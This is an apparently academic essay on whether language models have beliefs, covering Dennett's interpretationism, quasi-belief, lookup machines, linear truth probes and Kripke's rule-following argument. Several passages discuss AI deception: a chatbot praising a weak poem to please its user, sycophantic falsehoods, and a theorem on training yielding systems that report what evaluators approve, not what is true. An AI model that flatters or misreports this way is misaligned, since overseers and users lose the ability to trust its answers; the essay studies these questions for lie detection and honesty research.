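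Whether a way of predicting something is practical depends on who is predicting, so whether the thing has beliefs seems to depend on that too. In a thought experiment Dennett takes from Robert Nozick, Martians know so much physics that they can predict every movement on Wall Street without thinking of anyone as a believer. Dennett replies that they would still miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians' calculations don't group them together. An engineer who computes a chatbot's token probabilities is in a similar position, since the arithmetic doesn't show that "It's shut by then" and "You'll be too late" serve the same purpose. Dennett concludes that whether something has beliefs is an objective matter, though only someone who takes the intentional stance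 can detect them.

### Ten replies and one belief

Suppose a tourist office runs a chatbot whose system prompt lists local opening hours, including that the museum closes at four on Sundays. Under Dennett's rule, we attribute the belief that the museum closes then to the chatbot before it has produced a word. As Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing*, people converse for reasons, so an interpreter also has to attribute a desire to the chatbot, in this case to give visitors useful answers. The interpreter can then use the belief and the desire together to predict the chatbot's replies to all ten of these invented prompts.

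| What the user asks | Reply that fits the belief |
|---|---|
| When the museum closes on Sundays | Four o'clock |
| The same question in French | 16 heures |
| Whether to come at 4.30 on Sunday | No |
| Whether a guidebook that gives six o'clock is right | No |
| How long a visitor who arrives at 3.30 on Sunday can stay | Half an hour |
| For a Sunday afternoon plan with the museum and a river walk | The museum comes first |
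| Whether to visit on Sunday after a train that arrives at five | No, choose another day |
| For the latest Sunday start for a two-hour tour | Two o'clock |
| For the wording of a Sunday sign for the museum's door | A sign that gives four o'clock |
| Whether a shop that shuts at three on Sundays closes before the museum | Yes |

The replies share little wording, but anyone who knows the belief and the desire can work out all ten. They can also work out an eleventh, such as the reply to a visitor who asks whether finishing lunch at two leaves time for an hour-long film at the museum. If the museum moves its closing time to five and the office updates the prompt, six of the ten replies should change, and the interpreter can say which six without running the chatbot. A list of the prompts and replies alone would not support any of these further predictions.

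To predict what someone will do from this belief, the interpreter also has to know that half past three is half an hour before four, and that a sensible plan starts with the place that closes early. People share so much of this background that they rarely notice using it.

### Patterns and noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. His example is a set of six frames, each with ten rows of ninety black or white dots. The same program produced every frame by alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots and adding random noise, from very little to enough to hide the blocks completely. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A nearly clean frame needs far fewer, because the sender can describe the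 blocks and then list the few dots that don't fit. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that describing the blocks doesn't shorten the message.

The same sum works for a belief. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts about the museum's Sunday hours, each with just two possible replies, one of which fits the belief. Listing all the replies takes 1,000 bits. The alternative is to state the belief once, at a cost of perhaps a few dozen bits, and then list the exceptions. If p is the share of replies that don't fit, the exceptions take roughly 1,000 × H(p) bits, where

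H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If 5% of the replies don't fit the belief, recording which ones takes about 286 bits instead of 1,000. At 30% it takes about 881, a small saving. At 50% it takes the full 1,000, so stating the belief only makes the description longer. On this test, a chatbot that gave the wrong closing time in half its replies would have no belief about the closing time, and there is no sharp point between 5% and 50% at which the belief disappears.

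Interpreters rarely need the list of exceptions. The tourist office may be content to know that the chatbot believes the museum closes at four and gets about one reply in twenty wrong. Dennett compares two gamblers who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that fails less often. Both get rich, and which pattern is better depends on how costly errors are and how much work the bettor can do. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) develops this analogy into the view that a belief report only describes what someone believes and never captures it in full.

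Dennett also uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. This rule is enough to calculate the grid's future perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Someone who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly. But having a complete rule for the cells does not make the description of the chess player false, which supports Shevlin's point that a full account at a lower level need not rule out a mental one.

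### What makes ten dispositions one belief

A dispositionalist can accept the table and say that the belief is the chatbot's disposition to give those ten replies and others like them. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, asks what makes these replies alike. ("Interpretivism" is another name for interpretationism.) The chatbot has countless dispositions, including dispositions to use commas and to greet people politely. A dispositionalist needs a principle that determines which of them make up a given belief and explains why a set with so little in common counts as one thing.

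Curry considers two main explanations of why the dispositions that make up a belief belong together. The first is that a single inner state produces them. But then believing amounts to being in that state, which is a rival theory to dispositionalism. The second is that they match someone's model of how a person would act, think and feel if she took the world to be a certain way. Curry argues that Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are such models, so Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism is already a form of interpretationism. Curry thinks Marcus's definition, on which a believer is disposed to act as if something were true, is a fine first gloss. However, it doesn't specify exactly which dispositions belong to a belief, or explain how someone can have some of them and lack others.

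Curry compares belief to nutritiousness. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. Likewise, Curry holds that people could have all their present dispositions in a world without interpreters, but that none of these would make up beliefs. This seems to imply that no animal believed anything until some creature could attribute beliefs, which is hard to accept. Dennett's test avoids this problem because it requires only that a compact description exist, not that anyone use it. Curry is more convincing on the narrower point that anyone who sorts a model's outputs into beliefs relies on an idea of how a believer would behave. The five conditions for belief* also rely on such an idea, because they appeal to how readers would naturally interpret the text.

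Schwitzgebel starts from the reactions that people associate with a belief, whereas Dennett starts from what it would be rational to do. An interpretationist can therefore accept Moore and Botterill's example of someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m., since they expect the belief to predict nothing until we know whether there is a train to catch. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example of the agent in the virtual town also depends on a desire. Without the goal of holding a party, they write, little would unify the agent's many conversations that day. But they add that for both interpretationism and narrow dispositionalism, what counts in the end is how an agent is disposed to act. The two views should therefore seldom disagree about a particular model.

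Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT is not a thinker because thinkers are rational by nature and ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence. Their premise about evidence needs to be retested for each new model. Dennett's requirement is looser, since an interpreter begins by assuming perfect rationality and then lowers the standard to fit the case, as we do with forgetful friends. If the interpreter has to lower it too far, there is no clear answer about what the system believes.

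### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say an interpretationist should ask whether a mental explanation of a model is accurate, makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and lets people derive those predictions easily. The claim that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to use, but it fails because nobody can tell when an apple will want to fall except by seeing it fall. A mental explanation of ELIZA, the program that imitated a psychotherapist, also fails, because describing the program as a table of stock responses predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes.

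Lederman and Mahowald think modern models do much better. If a user tells one that Lu is a professor of French history and asks about Lu, it may output that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights also explain these answers, but in practice nobody can derive them from the weights. An interpreter who supposes that the model believes Lu is a history professor can predict the answers almost at once. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter who attributes that belief to it can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would no longer explain anything. If its answers on every topic were that inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

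Lederman and Mahowald's best-known argument starts from a rival idea, taken from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own. A photocopied page about Shakespeare, for example, refers to Shakespeare only because its author did. One objection is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can have meaning even if the model has no mind. The individual words can inherit their meanings from the training text, and the model arranges them intelligibly because that text was intelligible. If it had been trained on gibberish, it would produce gibberish.

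New names are harder to explain this way. The researchers asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, although nothing in the training data uses it for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist before the model drew them.

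On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. If the model has no intentions, someone else must have this one. Lederman and Mahowald expect models without post-training to be able to introduce names too, so they doubt that the intention comes from the people who rated the model's answers during that training. It might come from the person who wrote the prompt, but a random process could produce the same prompt. It might come from readers, but a simple version of that proposal implies that marks made by the wind would refer to Shakespeare if they happened to spell his name.

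The developers are the remaining candidates. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that their intentions in designing a model can give its output meaning and a truth-value. A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its maker intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. On this view, only the first team's model would produce meaningful text, which they find odd. The objection is not decisive, because the same number can be a temperature on one device and meaningless on another.

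The argument also assumes that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, rather than just coming with enough clues for readers to think of him. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with people who deny this, and claim only that such names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. That conclusion seems right, but it would support any theory on which models have these states, so it is no special reason to be an interpretationist.

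### Quasi-belief

Most philosophers don't think that being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one. Chalmers acknowledges this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) and proposes using the interpretationist's definition of belief to define *quasi-belief* instead. To have a quasi-belief is to be "behaviorally interpretable" as having the corresponding belief, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation (quoted in Congdon, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, 2025). He defines quasi-desires in the same way. The interpretation must make sense of the system's behaviour and help to predict more of it in a wide range of cases.

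Chalmers calls this view quasi-interpretivism. Interpretationists offer the definition as a theory of belief, which could be wrong, but Chalmers uses it to define a new term, "quasi-belief", so the only question is whether the term is useful. People who disagree about whether the tourist office's chatbot really believes anything can agree that it quasi-believes the museum closes at four. Schwitzgebel's belief* has a similar purpose, but it sets conditions on what the model must output, whereas Chalmers leaves those conditions to the interpretation. Much of Chalmers's paper is instead about which entity in a conversation has the quasi-beliefs.

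Dennett's view was once closer to this. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Stich notes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that whether this strategy succeeds is a practical question, which we can settle without asking if the system really has beliefs. By 1981 Dennett was claiming that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Chalmers also treats the strategy's success as a practical question, but he does not claim that success makes a system a believer.

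Chalmers warns that quasi-beliefs are easy to have and need not involve any mental states. A Roomba vacuum cleaner that uses a map has them, because we can interpret it as believing that the flat occupies a certain space and wanting to cross that space. Finding that a chatbot has quasi-beliefs is therefore no evidence that it has experiences.

### Thermostats and vacuum cleaners

Being predictable as a believer is an easy condition to meet. That does no harm when the condition defines a technical term, but it looks like a serious problem for interpretationism, which uses the same condition to define real belief. If the condition is enough for belief, a Roomba has beliefs. Dennett is happy to apply the intentional stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once told him "wants" to find the best way to ground. He thinks it would be hopeless to try to separate the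 things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat that way.

One reply appeals to parsimony. "It turns the boiler off when the room reaches the set temperature" describes a thermostat as briefly as any account of its beliefs would, and at least as accurately. Lederman and Mahowald judge a mental explanation partly by comparing it with the alternatives, and by that standard, attributing beliefs to the thermostat explains nothing more. The tourist office's chatbot is different, because nobody has a comparably short non-mental description that yields all ten of its replies.

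This reply makes belief depend on what other explanations people can find. If researchers developed an account of a model's inner workings that was as easy to use as "it believes the museum closes at four" and more accurate, the model, like ELIZA, would seem to have no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald think such an account is unlikely, since the methods for studying a network's workings are usually complicated themselves. Dennett could not accept this result, because in *True Believers* he treats it as intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. Parsimony is therefore a better reason to leave beliefs out of an explanation of a thermostat than to conclude that it has none.

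Dennett replies that belief comes in degrees. Crediting a thermostat with even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, is too generous, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and nothing in it is specifically about heat. Suppose we add a camera that can recognise shivering people, a microphone, enough geography to work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do unchanged, until in practice only one interpretation of its states makes sense, but no single addition turns it from a non-believer into a believer.

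The tourist office's chatbot is ahead of a thermostat on this scale in one respect and behind it in another. The closing time affects what the chatbot outputs about trains, tours, signs and shops, so it has far more connections than any thermostat. But its only link to the museum is a line that somebody typed. If a burst pipe shuts the museum at noon, the chatbot will keep sending visitors there, whereas a thermostat responds to the actual temperature. An agent that could check the museum's website would do better in this respect. Shanahan's point about evidence from the world therefore also fits Dennett's theory, in which such evidence makes a belief richer but is not required for having one.

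Treating belief as a matter of degree also makes it less dramatic to conclude that a language model has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many philosophical views, rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs. Someone can place a language model on the same scale without claiming that it is intelligent or conscious.

### Borrowed words

DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects to describing models in psychological vocabulary. Words such as "believe" and "want" normally refer to states of creatures with brains, so applying them to a model suggests that it has states of the same kind. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue may have been processing data about positions rather than pondering its moves. DeVita also cites research in which people saw more agency in a language model after as few as three exposures to its output. The quasi- prefix is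 meant to prevent such inferences, but DeVita thinks it leaves explanations that are psychological in name only. It could also lead researchers to overlook states of a model that have no counterpart in people.

DeVita instead draws "cognitive graphs" that use no psychological terms. A K-state, the counterpart of knowing, links a query to the relevant part of a store of information and then to an output. A B-state, the counterpart of believing, adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. A D-state, the counterpart of desiring, ranks the possible outputs relative to a goal and returns the highest.

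These graphs are neutral, but they are at least as easy to attribute to a system as quasi-beliefs. An ordinary search engine takes a query, consults a store of information and returns an output, so it appears to have K-states. The graphs also leave out what the stored information is and how it bears on the chatbot's plan. These are what an interpreter most needs to predict that the chatbot will put the museum before the river walk, and a belief report provides them.

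As for the suggestion of sameness, Grzankowski and colleagues note that we can attribute mental states to animals without supposing that the states are realised exactly as ours are. An interpretationist can treat models the same way. DeVita is probably right that many users will draw the wrong inference anyway, which is a good reason for companies to choose their words carefully but doesn't show that the attributions are false. The warning about overlooked states is more useful to researchers, who can look for such states while still using belief reports to predict what a model will output.

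### Whether the prefix postpones the question

Congdon likes the term quasi-belief but complains that using it avoids the interesting question. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, but the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree. Congdon argues that we eventually have to determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief.

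Congdon also argues that a model's quasi-beliefs depend so heavily on context that the term has limited use. An instruction to play a villain can reverse them. But the role explains the reversal, as it did for the chatbot that played a medieval sailor, and an interpreter who knows about the instruction can predict it. The objection would be much stronger if trivial changes of wording reversed a model's answers. Then the model would have no quasi-belief on the subject even by Chalmers's definition, because attributing one to it would fail to predict its behaviour in a wide range of cases.

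Whether it is a problem to postpone the question of belief depends on what someone wants to know. A tourist office can predict its chatbot's replies without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs, but a person who wonders whether it is wrong to delete the chatbot may need to decide. For Dennett, there is no further question to postpone, because a system that is reliably predictable as a believer is a believer. His view is hardest to accept when two different interpretations of a system's beliefs fit its behavior equally well.

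Suppose a chatbot praises a weak poem. One interpreter says it believes the poem is good, and another says it believes the poem is weak but wants to please the poet. More prompts will usually show which interpretation predicts better, for example by asking the chatbot to rank the poem among others without mentioning the poet. But Dennett thinks some rival interpretations could survive every such test. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, in different ways. Each makes some wrong predictions, which the other sometimes gets right, and over the years they do equally well. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the differences can go deeper, since Brown and Jones may disagree about what Ella will do next. Even then, he thinks,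 no further fact would make one of them right about what she believes.

If the chatbot were such a case, there would be no fact about whether it had lied about the poem or misjudged it. An evaluator testing for deception will want an answer, and a representationalist would look for one inside the network.

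## The view that belief needs more than a pattern of behaviour

Unlike Dennett, a representationalist thinks an inner state could settle whether the chatbot that praised a weak poem had misjudged it or lied. It misjudged the poem if the praise came from a state that represented the poem as good, and lied if that state represented the poem as weak. Other philosophers think belief requires a standard of correctness, because a belief, unlike a mere tendency, can be mistaken. On either view, a system could respond exactly as a believer would without having any beliefs.

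### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by searching a list. Its programmers have stored every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies sensibly to whatever the other types. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

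This machine could give all ten replies about the museum's closing time. It would also have given sensible replies to questions nobody asked, so it has the right dispositions as well as a good record. Yet Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster. Its replies about the late train and the sign on the door are separate entries, and it doesn't work out either one from the closing time. If the museum changed its hours, the programmers would have to rewrite every affected entry, whereas the tourist office only has to edit one line of its chatbot's prompt.

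Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be about 10³⁰¹ sensible texts of 1,000 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against the idea that intelligence *consists in* a capacity for sensible behaviour. On Dennett's theory, the machine seems to have beliefs, because we could predict its replies very well by attributing beliefs to it. On Schwitzgebel's theory, it doesn't, because it has no experiences and arguably makes no inferences. The example is therefore most effective against theories based only on outward behaviour.

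A language model can't be a complete list of replies either. A trillion weights can store only a tiny fraction of the entries such a list would need, so the model must compute most of its output from something more compact. Millière and Buckner describe a debate between people who credit models with human-like capacities and people who see only shallow pattern matching. The argument from size rules out the shallowest kind of matching, which is looking up stored replies, but it doesn't show that the model computes its replies from beliefs.

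### Stored beliefs as causes

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that psychology explains people's dispositions by their stored representations, and that beliefs are relations to those representations rather than the dispositions themselves. In an experiment they use as an example, people sort a deck of playing cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that people given the second instruction have a belief about the task that contains two negations, so they have to translate each card they see into negative terms. A dispositionalist can report that these people are disposed to sort more slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where that disposition comes from.

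They make a similar point about inference. After people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", a 3 flashed too briefly for them to notice makes them respond faster to an 8, but an 8 doesn't make them respond faster to a 3. The effect runs only from the "if" part to the "then" part, which suggests that people store the sentence in a form that has parts, and that mental processes respond to how those parts fit together.

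Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use the idea that beliefs are stored to answer a puzzle of Schwitzgebel's. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, but does she also believe that there are fewer than 127? Schwitzgebel thinks such questions have no definite answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she either has stored the claim that there are fewer than 127 or can work it out from her belief that there are eight. Working it out takes longer than recalling it, all else being equal, so experimenters could find out which she does by timing her.

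They also think that people store beliefs in separate fragments. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he used them on different occasions. If a language model stored information in fragments too, contradictory answers would not prove that it had no beliefs.

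The experiments are good evidence that structured inner states cause much of what people do. That beliefs *are* those states is a further claim. The arrangement of a glass's molecules explains why it breaks, but philosophers still disagree about whether fragility is that arrangement or something the arrangement gives rise to. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept the further claim because they think a theory of belief should follow whatever a successful science uses in its explanations. Schwitzgebel argues against it with his examples of aliens who have beliefs but whose internal structure is very different from ours.

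Their full theory is also demanding, because it uses laws of human psychology to define which relation to a representation counts as believing. In a 1959 experiment, people who received $1 for telling others that a dull task was fun later rated the task more highly than people who received $20. The usual explanation is that $1 was too little to justify a lie, so the people who received it relieved their discomfort about lying by deciding that the task had been enjoyable. If only states that follow such laws are beliefs, a model would need something like human discomfort to have beliefs. Most researchers who look for beliefs in models use a less demanding form of representationalism, which requires only an inner state that has the right content and functions roughly as a belief does.

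### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what that job involves. They begin by pointing out that an economist can find out how likely a person thinks rain is by paying her for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model. Researchers can, however, read every number inside a network, change any of them and run the network again from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did not plan far ahead. This reason is weaker now that agents carry out long tasks with tools, but looking inside the network still has the same advantages.

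They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* requires the state to be usually right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If researchers think they have found how a model marks statements as true, they can check that it marks "Paris is in France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. They can't test this with "Humans have free will", because nobody can say which mark is right. A model may still have false beliefs, but if it had hardly any true ones, its beliefs would not help explain why its output is so often correct.

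*Coherence* requires the model to mark related statements consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of each as false. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a model that marked both "even" and "odd" as true would be incoherent.

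*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading a model's internal representations should work across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein want this partly for practical reasons. A company that uses a model to interview job applicants may want to know what the model takes to be true of a candidate, but nobody has labelled examples for that. They admit that a system that tracked truth differently for each subject could still have beliefs in some sense, though it would not have a single belief-like representation.

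Finally, *use* requires the model to draw on the state when it produces text. Suppose researchers alter the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the statement as false. If the model uses the state, it should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a wet day. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change the state for "people" from plural to singular, they can predict that "is" will become more probable than "are" as the next word. The effect of a belief depends on what else the system is doing, because a speaker can use an accurate belief to lie as well as to tell the truth.

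### Reading truth from activations

The usual tool for finding such a state is a linear probe, a small program that researchers train separately from the model. They run many statements through the model, each with a label of true or false, and record the numbers at one layer for the last token of each statement. These numbers are called activations. If h is the list of activations, the probe calculates

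p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of the probe's own weights, w · h means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, b is a single number, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the propensity formula. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The probe never receives the words themselves.

Real models have thousands of activations per token, but two are enough for an invented example. Let w be (2, −1) and b be 0. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2.5 and p is 0.92. If "Paris is in Spain" produces (−1, 0.5), the sum is −2.5 and p is 0.08. Moving the activations in the direction of w always raises p, so researchers call w a truth direction. To test whether the model uses this direction, they can move the activations the other way. Subtracting w from the activations for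 "Paris is in France" gives (−0.5, 1.5), which lowers p to 0.08. They then let the model continue from the altered activations and check whether its output changes to match.

A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified simple statements with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation, so in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (also 2023) they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" tend to occur together would fail in a similar way.

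Herrmann and Levinstein also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which each statement and its negation receive opposite values, so it relies on coherence instead of accuracy. This method failed to generalise too. They argue that it failed because many properties besides truth are coherent. For example, "most Westerners believe this" would also usually give a statement and its negation opposite values.

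Later probes handle negation much better. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that sufficiently large models have a clear truth direction that carries over between sets of statements. It also describes Bürger and colleagues' finding that models have two such directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Probes still work best on facts that a model can recall directly, and less well when it has to work out intermediate results first.

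Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The title refers to attention heads, the separate units within a layer that move information between tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on single heads and on the main stream of activations that runs through the layers.

| Condition | How they tested it | Result |
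|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes classify statements as true or false | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering activations along the probe's direction | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by its function. The result for use is important because it shows that the model's output depends on the direction the probe found. The result for uniformity is weaker evidence, since training a probe on many subjects helps it find what they share. Evidence that a probe trained only on cities also worked for plants would be stronger.

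How well a probe works outside the domain it was trained on seems to depend on the kind of truth involved. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares the directions that probes find in different domains. A measure of how closely two directions align, adjusted for how the activations vary, accounts for 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain works in another, compared with 56% for the usual unadjusted measure. Post-training moves the direction for sycophantic falsehoods, which tell users what they want to hear, further from the directions for other kinds of truth and falsehood. A probe trained on facts about cities may therefore be unreliable for detecting whether a chatbot lied about a poem.

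### Inner states and the need for behaviour

In 2025 Chalmers proposed a broader programme called propositional interpretability. It would explain what happens inside an AI system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting a window open. One of its goals is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. A thought log for the chatbot with the poem would record whether it believes that the poem is weak, which is what a representationalist wants to know.

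Friedman and Duede object that researchers can't write such a log from inner states alone. A person can *accept* something, meaning treat it as settled for some purpose, without believing it. A builder planning a budget may accept that the work will cost the highest estimate while believing that it will cost less. Both states guide action, apply to any subject and should be fairly coherent, so a state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions could be either. Researchers can tell them apart only by comparing situations, because a belief responds to evidence and is otherwise stable, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell whether a model believes something, they would have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed, and observe what the model does.

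A probe's results also depend on what researchers choose to look for. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then used probes to look for a representation of the board. They got very different results depending on whether they labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". Likewise, a probe meant to detect truth may instead detect what is reasonable or widely known.

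Friedman and Duede compare this with the study of electric fish, which generate weak electric fields to find objects in the dark. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that those signals came from other fish and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

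The objection shows that behaviour is essential evidence about what an inner state does, but not that belief consists in behaviour. Similarly, doctors needed to know about patients' symptoms before they could interpret X-rays, but a fracture is distinct from the limp it causes. Friedman and Duede don't reject research on inner states, and Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition already requires an effect on output. Friedman and Duede's stronger point is that existing tests of use are too narrow, because labelling statements as true or false is only one of the many things a believer can do.

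### Honest answers and approved answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that behaviour has a limit of its own. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world, even if it is false. For example, a football referee who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes may honestly overrule a correct call.

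One of their examples is a system that learns to tell whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the feedback and makes no mistakes during training. Two very different systems would get a perfect score in training. One reports whether the code is correct, and the other reports whether the engineer would *call* it correct. They give the same answers until the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which only the first system reports.

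The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method does not favour any one of the systems that do equally well in training. Then training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict rather than an honest system. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible on that feedback will reproduce them and so be dishonest.

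The main theorem shows that training can't guarantee honesty if it rewards behaviour alone and treats equally successful systems alike. Such training could still produce an honest system. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that favours honest systems for some reason besides their scores. It also doesn't refute dispositionalism, since the two systems have different dispositions towards code with subtle bugs.

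Friedl and colleagues suggest that future training could also use feedback from inside the network. But probes face a similar ambiguity, because researchers can train them only on statements whose truth they can check, and for those statements "true" and "accepted by experts" nearly always coincide. The theorem doesn't apply to probes, so better ones may avoid the problem, for instance by combining accuracy with coherence and use.

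### Plus and quus

The idea that belief involves a standard owes much to Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. By that standard you should have answered 5. Every sum you have done fits both interpretations.

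Kripke argues that you can't have meant addition simply because you were disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so on this account someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit would be computing some other function perfectly. The account also fails for numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Most importantly, if you meant addition, you *ought* to answer 125, whatever you would in fact say.

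A language model raises the same problem. Suppose that, without a calculator, it adds short numbers correctly but often drops a digit from very long ones. We could say that it is adding and making mistakes, or that it is correctly performing an operation that differs from addition for long numbers. The outputs fit both descriptions. We prefer the first because users want sums and developers trained the model to provide them. Kripke similarly remarked that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do.

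Dispositionalists can appeal to what someone would answer under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and no slips. Kripke responds that we can't say what counts as a slip until we know which function the person means. Philosophers still argue about whether that response succeeds. Even if it does, it gives no special support to the search for inner states, because we would also have to explain what makes an inner symbol mean plus rather than quus. Kripke's sceptic challenges every fact about a person that might settle what they mean. Anyone who uses the argument to show that models have no beliefs therefore has to explain why it doesn't show the same about people.

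### The parrot that says "red"

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, describes a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't have the concept *red*. It doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to say that the thing is coloured, as ruling out that it is green all over, or as following from its being scarlet. Responding reliably can't be enough to have a concept, since iron also responds reliably to damp by rusting.

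A language model that takes only text as input is almost the reverse of Brandom's parrot. It can produce all these inferences about red things but can't respond to a red thing in front of it. Many current models also accept images, so they can do both. The example shows that a narrow disposition is not enough for having a concept, but it doesn't describe today's models.

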